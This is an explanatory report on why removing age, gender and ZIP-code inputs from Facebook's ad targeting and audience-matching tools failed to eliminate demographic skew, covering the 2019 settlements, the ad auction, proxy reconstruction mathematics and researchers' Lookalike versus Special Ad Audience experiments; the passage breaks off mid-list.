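# When removing a sensitive input from an optimizing system fails: evidence from online advertising

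## How online ads reach people, and what the settlements removed

Facebook sells advertisers access to chosen groups of its users. Until 2019, employers, landlords and lenders in the United States could choose those groups by age, gender and ZIP code. In March 2019 the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, settled five legal actions over discrimination and agreed to remove those options for housing, job and credit ads. It also agreed to remove age, gender and several other demographic fields from a tool that finds new audiences for advertisers. Researchers who bought ads and counted who received them kept finding audiences skewed by gender, age and race. This happened partly because a system that learns to predict clicks can pick up the effect of a trait from other data about the same person, and partly because advertisers make only some of the choices that determine who sees an ad.

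### From the advertiser's choices to a user's screen

An imaginary trucking company in Ohio wants to advertise for drivers on Facebook. Before the ad can run, the company has to choose its content (headline, text and image), who should see it, and how much to pay (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019, *Discrimination through optimization*).

Facebook has given advertisers many ways to choose an audience. When Ali and colleagues wrote their paper, an advertiser could pick from over 1,000 well-defined attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. It could also upload a list of names, addresses or other personal details and have Facebook find those people (a Custom Audience), or ask for other users who resemble them (a Lookalike Audience). Whichever method the trucking company uses, it ends up with a pool of users who may see its ad. The advertiser's choice of this pool is called targeting.

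The advertiser chooses what it wants to pay for, such as views, clicks or sales, and sets a daily or lifetime budget. Suppose the trucking company asks for clicks on its application page and offers $50 a day. Facebook, not the company, then decides which members of the pool see the ad. This decision is called delivery.

Delivery can easily be the larger of the two choices. Suppose 400,000 adults fit the trucking company's targeting and $50 buys 5,000 views. Even if nobody sees the ad twice, Facebook shows it to only 1.25% of those adults on the first day. An advertiser who targets very broadly, perhaps to be fair, leaves nearly all of the selection to the platform.

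### The auction

Facebook makes the selection one view at a time. When somebody scrolling through the app is about to reach a spot for an ad, the system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person and runs an auction among them. The highest bid does not always win. As Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a white paper by the company's staff, explains, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value":

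total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, here a click. The estimated action rate is a machine learning model's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. The model uses the person's behavior on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day and past interactions between people and ads. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate gives the expected payment. For example, a bid of ten dollars per click and a rate of one click per hundred views give an expected payment of ten cents per view. Machine learning models also produce the quality score, based on factors that include how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational.

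Facebook used to define these terms differently. In the documentation that Ali and colleagues quoted in 2019, the action rate described how users in general responded to an ad, and the prediction about the individual user was part of the quality term. Both versions of the score include a prediction about the individual user.

Meta's platform generally sets bids automatically, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The advertiser specifies a budget, and the platform works out a bid for each user. Because Meta sets these bids and does not report them, Imana and colleagues treat all the terms of the formula as under the control of Meta's machine learning. An advertiser can still cap what Facebook may bid, according to Ali and colleagues, but a cap does not distinguish between users.

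Meta also applies what it calls a pacing multiplier, which speeds up or slows down an ad's delivery so that the budget does not run out too early or too late. Platforms sometimes disregard a bid from a recent winner to avoid showing one person the same advertiser repeatedly in quick succession.

To illustrate the formula, the trucking company competes with a shoe shop for two users, Dana and Lee, who each fit both advertisers' targeting. The bids, rates and scores are invented, and for simplicity each advertiser bids the same amount for both users.

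| User | Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Trucking job | $10 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Dana | Shoes | $4 | 4% | 0.02 | **0.18** |
| Lee | Trucking job | $10 | 3% | 0.02 | **0.32** |
| Lee | Shoes | $4 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Lee sees the job ad, but Dana sees the shoe ad. The trucking company bid two and a half times as much as the shoe advertiser, but the model predicts that Dana is four times as likely to click on the shoe ad as on the job ad. The trucking company would have to bid more than $16 to win Dana's view at that click rate.

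The trucking company did not distinguish between Dana and Lee. If Dana is a woman and Lee is a man, and predicted click rates for trucking jobs tend to be lower for women, then repeating this auction thousands of times produces a mostly male audience, even though the ad's targeting covered everyone. This can happen even if the predictions are accurate and women do click less often on ads for trucking jobs. The auction is part of an optimizer, a process that adjusts a system or its choices to raise a score, and the score does not include who hears about the job. The value of removing gender from the model's inputs depends on whether the model needs it to predict 1% for Dana and 3% for Lee.

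### Counting who saw an ad

Facebook reports both an ad's impressions, the number of times it was on a screen, and its reach, the number of different people who saw it. The makeup of an audience can look quite different under the two measures. If 100 women each see the trucking ad six times and 300 men each see it twice, women account for half of the 1,200 impressions but only a quarter of the 400 people reached. Reach is usually the better measure of who hears about a job. Ali and colleagues used reach in their measurements, whereas the remedy Meta adopted after 2022 uses impressions.

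From here on, skew means a difference between the demographic make-up of the people an ad reaches and that of a stated baseline. An audience that is 60% women is skewed relative to an even split, but not relative to a pool of users that is 60% women. The term applies whatever the cause, which can be an advertiser deliberately excluding people, a model's predictions, or other advertisers' bids that day.

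### From a test ad to a settlement

Public attention first focused on the advertisers. In October 2016, ProPublica reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. It targeted people looking for a home and excluded all users whom Facebook had labeled with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The ad was not for housing itself, as a clarification to the article explains. But the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference or limitation based on race, and the reporters had shown how easily an advertiser could set one up.

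Facebook replied that "Ethnic Affinity" was not the same as race, which it did not ask its members about. It assigned the label based on the pages and posts that people had liked or engaged with. The company also said that an advertiser might have an innocent reason to exclude a group, such as leaving the Hispanic group out of an English-language campaign to compare its performance with that of a Spanish one.

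A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race, gender or age, on which a decision is not supposed to depend. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a sensitive attribute. For example, Facebook had no field for race, but a label built from people's likes gave advertisers much of the information such a field would have given them. A proxy's name doesn't have to suggest the attribute. A ZIP code can be a proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighborhoods. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which no single input was a strong proxy but several together formed one.

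Two groups of plaintiffs sued within weeks, in November 2016, and a labor union and several older workers filed a charge over age discrimination in job ads in January 2018. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three regional fair housing groups sued in March 2018. By then Facebook had withdrawn some of its race-based options, so the plaintiffs tested others. The Alliance placed ads for a fictional real estate company and asked Facebook not to show them to "parents with toddlers", "moms of high school kids" and similar groups. Together, those exclusions would keep out most people with children, according to the complaint as summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*. Facebook argued, among other things, that federal law protected it from liability for what its users publish, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged discriminatory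 conduct by Facebook itself. The parties settled before the court ruled on those arguments.

The settlement of March 2019 covered this suit and four other actions. Facebook paid the fair housing groups $1.95 million and gave them $500,000 in advertising credit. It also made changes to its product, which mattered more. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg (2019), announced in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* that advertisers could no longer target housing, employment or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

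The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counsel in one of the cases, made the detailed terms available as *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief*. Facebook had until September 30, 2019 to build a separate route through its main ad-buying tool for housing, employment and credit ads, and until the end of that year to extend equivalent limits to its other tools. Targeting around a town or an address had to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. This rule responded to the plaintiffs' allegation that targeting narrow areas could have an adverse impact by race or national origin, according to the ACLU's joint statement with Facebook, *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019). Advertisers could use the remaining interest and behavior options to include people but not to exclude them.

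Facebook also had to withdraw any targeting option that described a protected group or was "semantically or conceptually related" to one. Under the definitions attached to that phrase, an option had to go if its name described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one. An interest with a neutral name would have passed even if 90% of its followers were women. Testing names was workable given how many options Facebook had, and the plaintiffs had a say in which options stayed, but the test caught only proxies that a person could recognize by reading a list.

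These limits have lasted well beyond the agreement's three-year term. According to Meta's developer documentation, *Ads and Commerce*, the settings for housing, employment and financial ads in 2026 still include all genders and impose a minimum radius. They also fix the age range at 18 to 65 and over, except for some credit ads in Europe.

### Three kinds of removal

"Taking gender out of the system" can mean three different things, and the differences matter for the rest of this report. Facebook could remove an option from advertisers, an input from a model, or a disparity from the result, and over the years it has done all three.

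| What goes | Where Facebook or Meta did this | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| An option for advertisers | The 2019 ban on age, gender and ZIP-code targeting | The platform's predictions and its auction |
| An input to a model | The 2019 change to the Lookalike tool; the later removal of some features from delivery models | The goal of the model, and its other inputs |
| A disparity in the result | The Variance Reduction System, which followed a 2022 settlement | The predictions themselves, though the system adjusts their effect in the auction |

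The ban on age and gender targeting stops a trucking company from asking for men only, but it doesn't change the numbers in Dana's and Lee's auction. In the agreement, "targeting" meant advertisers' use of audience tools. For its own algorithms, Facebook promised only to work with outside experts to study "the potential for unintended bias".

Advertisers kept a version of the Lookalike tool, later named Special Ad Audience, but its model could no longer consider age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields. Meta classifies this as a change to targeting, since advertisers used the tool to choose their audiences. But the change worked by removing inputs, because a model still looked for similar people using less information about them.

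Both of these are specification-level fixes, which change what a system is told, given or allowed to use but not the goal it optimizes. The Variance Reduction System, a different kind of fix, compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts the ad's chances in later auctions to make the two groups more alike.

Meta has also removed inputs from the delivery models for housing, employment and credit ads shown to people in the United States and Canada. Its 2023 white paper describes an effort, again based largely on names, to find and remove features that use traits people report about themselves, features whose names suggest a protected characteristic, and the interest categories already closed to advertisers in 2019.

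The late date of that effort limits what one can conclude from a skewed audience. The 2019 agreement did not forbid the delivery models to use gender or age. In June 2022 the US government alleged that the algorithms choosing who received housing ads relied in part on protected characteristics, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*. So when an ad with neutral targeting reached mostly men in, say, 2020, the model may have reproduced the effect of gender from other data, or it may have had gender as an input. The Lookalike tool is a clearer case because the agreement named the fields its model could not use.

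## Why a predictor can recover an attribute it is not given

A click model with no gender field estimates Dana's chance of clicking as roughly the click rate of people whose other data resemble hers. If most of those people are women, the estimate will be close to the rate for women. This is proxy reconstruction, in which a trained system recovers the predictive effect of a missing attribute from the remaining inputs. Probability theory explains how this happens and when removing an attribute does work.

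### The identity

Let Y be the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none), X the inputs the model still has, and D the removed attribute. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with the same X, which here is their click rate. No other prediction based on X has a smaller average squared error, so a good model with plenty of click data will come close to it.

Now take all the people who share one value of X and sort them by D. The click rate of the whole set is the average of the subgroups' click rates, with each subgroup counted in proportion to its size:

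E[Y | X] = Σ_d E[Y | X, d] × P(d | X)

The symbol Σ_d means "add up over the possible values of D". E[Y | X, d] is what the best model with access to the attribute would predict for a person with inputs X and attribute d. P(d | X) is the proportion of people with inputs X who have that attribute, so it amounts to a guess at the attribute from the other inputs. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) applies the identity to insurance premiums. An insurer that ignores gender still charges premiums that depend on gender through P(d | X). The guess is implicit, so no part of the insurer's model, or of a click model, has to compute it.

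The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any outcome, inputs and attribute. But it describes an ideal predictor, which a real model approximates well only if it is flexible enough and has enough data. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, expected proxy discrimination to become a bigger problem as AI gets smarter and datasets grow. In the formula, datasets with more inputs sharpen P(d | X), and a better model comes closer to E[Y | X].

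### One strong proxy

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large. Members of A click on an ad 4% of the time, members of B click 2% of the time, and nothing except group affects clicking. The platform deletes the group field from its model. It still knows who follows a certain motorsport page, which 90% of group A and 10% of group B do. To collect training data, it shows the ad to 10,000 random people, with these results on average:

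| | Group A | Group B | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the page | 4,500 people, 180 clicks | 500 people, 10 clicks | 3.8% |
| Does not follow it | 500 people, 20 clicks | 4,500 people, 90 clicks | 2.2% |

The model has no access to the two middle columns. It only has to learn the click rates in the last column, which already reflect the effect of group. The identity gives the same rates: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 2% = 3.8% for followers, and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2% for everyone else.

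If the platform then shows the ad to the half of its users with the highest predicted click rates, the audience is the page's followers, 90% of whom belong to group A. They click at a rate of 3.8%. With the group field still in place, the audience would have come entirely from group A and clicked at 4%. A random half of users would have been evenly divided between the groups and clicked at 3%. When the field is deleted, the platform therefore loses only a fifth of the extra clicks it gained from prediction, and group B's share of the audience rises from zero to 10%.

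The size of the difference in click rates does not affect this result. If A clicked at 3.1% and B at 2.9%, the predictions would be 3.08% and 2.92%, and the top-scoring half would still be 90% A, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. In a real auction, bids and quality scores also affect the order, so such a small difference would often not change who wins.

### Nine weak proxies

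An obvious next step is to delete the motorsport page as well. Suppose the platform does this and has nine other pages left, each of which 70% of group A and 30% of group B follow. Suppose also that, within each group, following one page makes a person no more likely to follow another. Any single page is a poor clue to a person's group. But anyone who guesses that people who follow at least five of the nine belong to A, and that the rest belong to B, will be right about 90% of the time:

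126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ + 84 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3³ + 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3² + 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.901

The five terms are the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of the pages point to the right group.

A click model can produce the same split without this vote. People who follow more of the pages click more often, and the model can capture that by giving each page a small positive weight. Its best prediction of the click rate rises from about 2% for somebody who follows none of the pages to 3.4% for five and almost 4% for all nine. The top-scoring half of users are those who follow five or more, and again 90% of them belong to A.

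Deleting pages one by one makes slow progress (where scores tie, chance decides who gets into the top half):

| Pages left | Group A's share of the top-scoring half |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 1 | 70% |

If the platform had kept the motorsport page alongside these nine, the best combination of all ten would have identified the group 95% of the time. Deleting that page, the worst proxy, therefore lowers group A's share of the audience from 95% to 90%. A rule against any input that matches the group more than 80% of the time would exclude the motorsport page but allow the other nine.

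Real inputs overlap more than these do, since somebody who follows one truck page will probably follow another. Nine pages with the same followers would be no more informative than one, and group A's share would stay at 70%. Overlap makes each added input less informative, but an advertising platform has far more than nine inputs.

### When removal works

Removing the sensitive input is guaranteed to work if the remaining inputs carry no information about the group. P(d | X) is then the same for everybody and equals the group's share of the population. If half of each group followed the motorsport page, for example, both predictions would be 3%. The inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so any score a model computes from them does too, regardless of how the model was trained.

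Few real datasets meet this condition. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) reviewed eight tools that US police, courts and parole boards use to predict outcomes such as new crimes and missed court dates. All eight exclude race and six exclude education, but all eight use criminal history, which is probably also correlated with race. They doubt that excluding every correlate of race can work in practice, because nearly all the inputs to such tools are correlated with it.

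The condition is stricter than necessary. Inputs can reveal a person's group without skewing the scores, as long as nothing they reveal helps to predict the outcome. If groups A and B clicked at the same rate, and followers of the motorsport page clicked no more than other people, a model could identify everyone's group from the page, but this would not help it predict clicks.

Deleting an attribute can also leave the platform's audience unchanged. It alters the best predictor only if the attribute adds information beyond the other inputs, that is, if E[Y | X, D] differs from E[Y | X]. The attribute adds none when the other inputs fully determine a person's group. If everyone in A and nobody in B followed the motorsport page, the model would predict click rates of 4% for A and 2% for B with or without a group field. The attribute also adds nothing when people with the same other inputs click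 at the same rate regardless of group.

Lindholm and colleagues express the average squared difference between predictions made with and without D as the average variance of E[Y | X, D] among people who share the same X. This variance falls to zero as X identifies a person's group more precisely, so deleting D changes the predictions least when the proxies are strongest.

A model's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether removal has worked. Yang and Dobbie cite the makers of a tool for predicting violence by people with mental disorders, who dropped race and found that the new models "differed only trivially in accuracy". This could mean that race had predicted nothing that the other inputs didn't, or that the other inputs had identified race so well that its effect survived. By contrast, the tool used by Virginia's sentencing commission lost some predictive power when the commission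 left race out, so the remaining inputs cannot have replaced race completely.

### Stand-ins and inputs that predict in their own right

In the worked example, following the motorsport page helps predict clicks only because it indicates membership in group A. Among members of the same group, followers click no more than non-followers.

In a different version of the example, people who follow the page like trucks, and people who like trucks click on the ad. Followers click 3.8% of the time and everyone else clicks 2.2% of the time, regardless of group. The model makes the same two predictions as before, and the top-scoring half is still 90% group A. Here, though, following the page predicts clicks in its own right and happens to be more common in group A, so the model has not reconstructed group membership.

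Yang and Dobbie separate the two effects with a standard result about linear models, the omitted-variable formula. When an analyst leaves the attribute out of a model, the weight on a remaining input becomes

β₂ + β₃ × α

Here β₂ is how much the outcome changes with the input among people of the same group, β₃ is how much it changes with group among people with the same input, and α is how much the probability of belonging to group A changes with the input. That probability is 10% for people who don't follow the motorsport page and 90% for people who do, so α is 0.8. The weight is 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points in the first story and 1.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points in the second, and a model without the attribute learns only this total.

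Many inputs predict an outcome both directly and by standing in for an attribute that was left out. Yang and Dobbie invented a set of 100 defendants in which a criminal record raises the chance of missing a court date by 54 percentage points among people of the same race. Being Black raises it by 33 points among people with the same record. Black defendants in the example are also more likely to have a record. If an analyst leaves race out, the weight on a record rises to about 71 points, 17 of which are the effect of race.

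The two parts can also have opposite effects. In an example by Lindholm and colleagues, women make more health insurance claims than men. If women also smoked less than men, an insurer that ignored gender would underestimate the cost of smoking, because smokers would mostly be men, who claim less for reasons unrelated to smoking.

Some proxies for a sensitive attribute are also legitimate predictors, so deleting every proxy can discard useful information. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, by Lindholm and colleagues, gives a policyholder's native language as an input that may do little except stand in for race. Diabetes is more common in some ethnic groups but also predicts medical costs directly, so the paper aims to keep such inputs in the model and stop them from acting as proxies. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), which tested a way of training a network's internal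 features to hide an attribute, gives the example of a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse. The job suggests that the applicant is a woman, but a bank has good reason to consider employment history.

A system's outputs rarely show which kind of input produced them. In both stories, an outsider who counts the imaginary ad's audience finds that 90% of it belongs to group A. As *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out, measuring a disparity does not establish its cause, although the cause can matter for legal liability and for choosing a fix.

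Comparing the page's followers across groups could distinguish the two explanations. If the page is a stand-in for group membership, followers in A click at 4% and followers in B at 2%. If it predicts clicks independently, both click at 3.8%. The comparison requires each person's group, inputs and clicks, which the platform may have but an outsider usually doesn't. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson) presents algorithms that search a model for components that act as proxies. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) later proposed ways to measure the size of the effect. Both approaches use the model and its data.

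Even the full data may not settle what a difference between groups means. Virginia's commission left race out partly because it believed race was "standing in" for things it could not easily measure, such as poor schools and a lack of jobs. If so, β₃ in the formula is not an effect of race itself. With better data on schools and jobs, some of what looks like a proxy for race might turn out to predict the outcome in its own right.

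### Redundant encoding and the Likes study

Computer scientists described the problem well before the Facebook settlements. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) included "discrimination based on redundant encoding" in a catalog of unfair practices. It defined this as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. Its best-known example was redlining, the denial of financial services to particular neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color.

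Dwork and colleagues argued that deleting Facebook's fields for a user's sex and for whether the user was interested in men or women would almost surely not hide that somebody was gay, because months or years of online activity could carry the same information. They cited an informal study that had predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. They added that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if the user, the ad network and the advertiser are all unaware of it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) rejected "fairness through unawareness" for the same reason and credited the point to a 2008 paper.

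The best-known measurement of how much Facebook data reveals is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). Kosinski and colleagues studied 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had shared their Facebook Likes through an app. The data covered 55,814 different Likes, with a median of 68 per person. The researchers condensed the Likes into 100 variables, fitted simple regression models to predict each trait, and tested the models on volunteers whose data they had not used for fitting.

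The models scored 95% at distinguishing African American from white users and 93% at distinguishing men from women. Each score is the probability that the model ranks two people, one chosen at random from each group, in the correct order, not the percentage of people it labels correctly. The motorsport page in the worked example scores 90% on the same measure. For age, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75.

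Much of this accuracy came from Likes with no obvious connection to the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular but only moderately informative Likes, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". A single random Like gave better predictions than chance, and each additional Like improved them by a smaller amount. The nine weak proxies work in much the same way.

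Kosinski and colleagues trained their models to predict traits, using people whose traits were known. A click model is trained to predict clicks and is not given the traits. The study is therefore evidence about only one part of the identity, P(d | X), which can evidently be far from the population average when X includes Likes. How much this matters for a particular ad depends on the other part, on how differently people with the same inputs but different traits respond to it.

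The data are old and come from volunteers, collected when Likes were public by default. Later work extends the finding to other traits and other digital traces. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted income from the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans, with a correlation of up to 0.43. The Facebook data improved the predictions even when the model already had socio-demographic variables. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, lists smartphone metrics, language patterns and counts of posts and followers among the traces researchers can use. Sapiezynski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about a deployed system. They found that Facebook's audience-matching tool produced almost as much gender skew without the gender field as with it.

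### Averaging over the population

The identity also suggests a repair. The trouble comes from P(d | X), the weights that differ from person to person. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, and later Lindholm and colleagues proposed what is essentially the same method, which replaces those weights with one set for everybody:

corrected prediction = Σ_d E[Y | X, d] × P(d)

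An analyst fits a model that includes the attribute. For each person, the analyst then computes a prediction for every possible value of the attribute, ignoring the person's actual value, and averages these predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population.

In the worked example, the full model predicts 4% for anyone in A and 2% for anyone in B, whether or not they follow the motorsport page. Averaging the two predictions gives everyone a score of 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3%. The scores no longer favor either group or help the platform find people who will click.

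In the second story, where people who like trucks click more, averaging leaves the predictions at 3.8% and 2.2% and the audience at 90% group A. Averaging removes only the part of an input's effect that comes from standing in for the attribute, so it addresses objections to reconstructing the attribute but does little for someone who objects to the skew. Lindholm and colleagues also distinguish indirect use of a protected trait from unequal results.

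Their own example, with invented data, falls between these extremes. Women make up 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers. The figures are claims per 100 units of insurance exposure:

| | Women | Men | Gender ignored | Averaged over the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Non-smokers | 21.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

If the insurer ignores gender, smoking appears to add 5.3 claims, but after averaging it adds 1.6. About 70% of the apparent effect of smoking therefore came from gender.

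For Yang and Dobbie's invented defendants, a model that includes race predicts an average risk 60 percentage points higher for Black than for white defendants. Leaving race out achieves most of the reduction, bringing the difference to about 35 points, and averaging brings it to 27. The large remaining gap exists because more of the Black defendants have criminal records. Yang and Dobbie also tested two corrections of this general kind on real data from New York City's pretrial system. With either correction, the algorithm would detain substantially fewer Black defendants than commonly used algorithms would.

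Pope and Sydnor had in mind inputs such as ZIP codes and credit scores, which predict well but also correlate with protected traits. They argue that averaging removes the proxy effects of these inputs and preserves more accuracy than banning them. But in the smoking example, the averaged premiums would cover only 110.8 of the 112 in claims, and the insurer would have to adjust the weights or the general price level to make up the difference.

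Averaging is also difficult when a proxy is perfect. Lindholm and colleagues imagine a dataset in which one category of education is a girls' college. No man belongs to that category, so the insurer cannot use the data to estimate what a man with that education would cost. It has to drop the input or make an assumption it cannot check. An advertising platform with thousands of inputs would probably have many combinations of them that occur in only one group.

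The greatest practical difficulty is that the analyst needs the attribute to fit E[Y | X, d]. A company that has deleted gender from its records to treat men and women alike can no longer make the correction. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) reduce the requirement with a neural network that learns from customers with and without a recorded attribute. On synthetic data, the network did much better than a model fitted only to customers with complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with insurers that hold the attribute only in a privacy-protected form. Both methods still need some information about the attribute. Facebook had its users' gender and age, but it would have needed another source for race.

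## What happened when Facebook took demographic fields out of audience matching

Suppose the trucking company in Ohio has 400 drivers and wants to advertise to more people like them. Until 2019, it could have given Facebook the drivers' email addresses and asked for a Lookalike Audience. The settlement reduced the data the tool could use for job, housing and credit ads. Facebook kept the original tool for other ads and ran both versions for about three years, so researchers could give each one the same list and compare the results. The comparison is an unusually direct public test of what removing inputs does to a large commercial system.

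### From a list to an audience

An advertiser began with a source audience, a group of Facebook users it already had some connection with. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), the complaint that opened the government's housing case, describes four ways to create one. The advertiser could upload contact details, or have Facebook gather people who had used the advertiser's app, engaged with its posts or visited its website, where a piece of Facebook code called a pixel recorded visits. A machine learning algorithm then searched for other users who resembled the source audience in what Facebook's help page called "demographics, interests and behaviors".

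The new audience was usually much larger than the list. Its minimum size was 1% of the target country's population, which in the United States meant 2.3 million people, according to Sapiezynski and colleagues. The trucking company's list of 400 drivers would have produced an audience of 2.3 million users, almost all chosen by the algorithm.

The settlement left this procedure and the minimum size alone. It changed only the data that the algorithm could consider, as the text published by the ACLU sets out:

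| | Still allowed | Barred |
|---|---|---|
| Profile fields | Country, region, profession, field of study | Age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in", ZIP code |
| Behavior | Activity involving ads, apps, pages and pixels | Activity involving Facebook Groups |

"Interested in" was presumably the profile field where users could say whether they were interested in men or women. Data on users' ordinary interests remained available through the pages they followed, and Kosinski and colleagues had predicted gender, race and age from that kind of data. Profession and field of study can also be strong clues to gender.

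Facebook also had to market the tool without human models and give it a name that did not refer to people who "look like" the advertiser's customers, so it called the tool "Special Ad Audience".

### Gender

Sapiezynski and colleagues ran their ads between October 20 and December 15, 2019, after the September deadline for the change. They could not use a job ad, because Facebook automatically detected job, housing and credit ads and would have blocked the researchers from using the old tool. Instead they advertised Google's search engine, with the text "Search the web for information". Every ad in the main comparison had the same content.

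For the gender test, the researchers made seven lists of 10,000 New York voters each, ranging from 0% to 100% men. They gave each list to both tools, asked for the smallest possible audience, ran the ad and recorded the gender breakdown that Facebook reported.

The all-women list produced an audience that was 96.1% women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. The all-men list produced over 99% men with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. Switching from the all-women list to the all-men list therefore raised the proportion of men by about 95 percentage points with the gender field and about 86 points without it, so roughly nine-tenths of the effect remained. For some lists, the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant.

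Removing the fields had some effect. With the all-men list, women's share of the audience rose from less than 1% to somewhat less than 5%. An employer with an all-male workforce might therefore have reached several times as many women with the new tool, but women would still have been a very small part of its audience.

The ads also reached more men than the lists alone would suggest. A list that was half men produced a Lookalike audience that was about 70% men. Earlier studies had found a similar skew toward men, and Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that Facebook's delivery system or competition from other advertisers may have caused it. Either would affect both tools equally, so comparing the tools with each other is more informative than comparing either one with an even split.

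### Age

The researchers also made six lists that each contained voters from a single age group:

| Age group of the list | Audience in that group, Lookalike | Audience in that group, Special Ad | Average age, Lookalike | Average age, Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 25–34 | 66.9% | 62.9% | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% | 46.1 | 44.3 |
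| 55–64 | 39.6% | 31.3% | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% | 63.5 | 57.7 |

Removing the age field had more effect than removing gender, at least for the older lists. Many of the people whom the new tool added were in a neighboring age group. With the list of 35- to 44-year-olds, for example, the share of the audience aged 25 to 34 rose from 34.0% to 49.4%. One would expect this if the remaining data indicated age well but imprecisely. People of 34 and 36 probably behave alike on Facebook, so they would be hard to separate without the age field.

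Removing the demographic fields did not reduce the age skew for the youngest list. People under 35 made up 99.6% of the audience with the old tool and 99.8% with the new one. Older workers had complained to the government about job ads that did not reach them, and an employer with a very young staff could still have run such an ad with the new tool.

Lists that mixed the youngest and oldest voters gave a stranger result. When 80% of the voters on a list were 65 or over and the rest were 18 to 24, the younger group made up 70.1% of the Lookalike audience and 65.1% of the Special Ad audience, while the older group made up only 10.0% and 7.7%. The figures don't show whether the matching or the later delivery of the ad caused this skew toward young people, but removing the age field did not correct it.

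### A list of employees

An employer would be more likely to upload a list of its staff than a list of voters chosen by gender. Two ProPublica reporters suggested trying this with Facebook's own workforce. The researchers generated 12 million email addresses by putting every combination of two to five letters in front of "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they generated random US phone numbers until they had another 11,000 matches. They made a Special Ad audience from each list and ran a generic job ad to both at the same time, with the same budget.

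The audience based on Facebook employees was 88% men, compared with 54% for the audience based on the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the ad's audience was considerably more male than the company's workforce. One possible reason is that the tool selects a very small part of the population, which can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in who gets selected. Suppose that similarity scores follow a bell curve among both men and women, and that the average man scores half a standard deviation higher than the average woman. Men would then make up about 60% of the top-scoring half of users but about 80% of the top 1%.

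Sapiezynski and colleagues caution that a single experiment cannot show how large the problem would be for other employers. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* (2019), which reported on the study, also described an ad for drivers from a real employer, Dolese Bros., which had no preference for men. More than 20,000 people saw the ad in ten days, and ProPublica found that 87% of them were men. That figure does not show how much of the imbalance came from an audience tool and how much came from delivery.

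### Race and political affiliation

Facebook reports the age and gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. They drew source lists of 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters from these records, along with a separate reference list of 900,000 voters for each group. They then estimated how much of each reference list was in each new audience.

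They did this without running any ads. Before an advertiser pays for an ad, Facebook estimates how many people it could reach in a day. The researchers entered the largest budget allowed, $1 million a day, and used the lower end of each estimate. Their example has three steps:

1. Target the white reference list alone. The estimate is 81,000 people.
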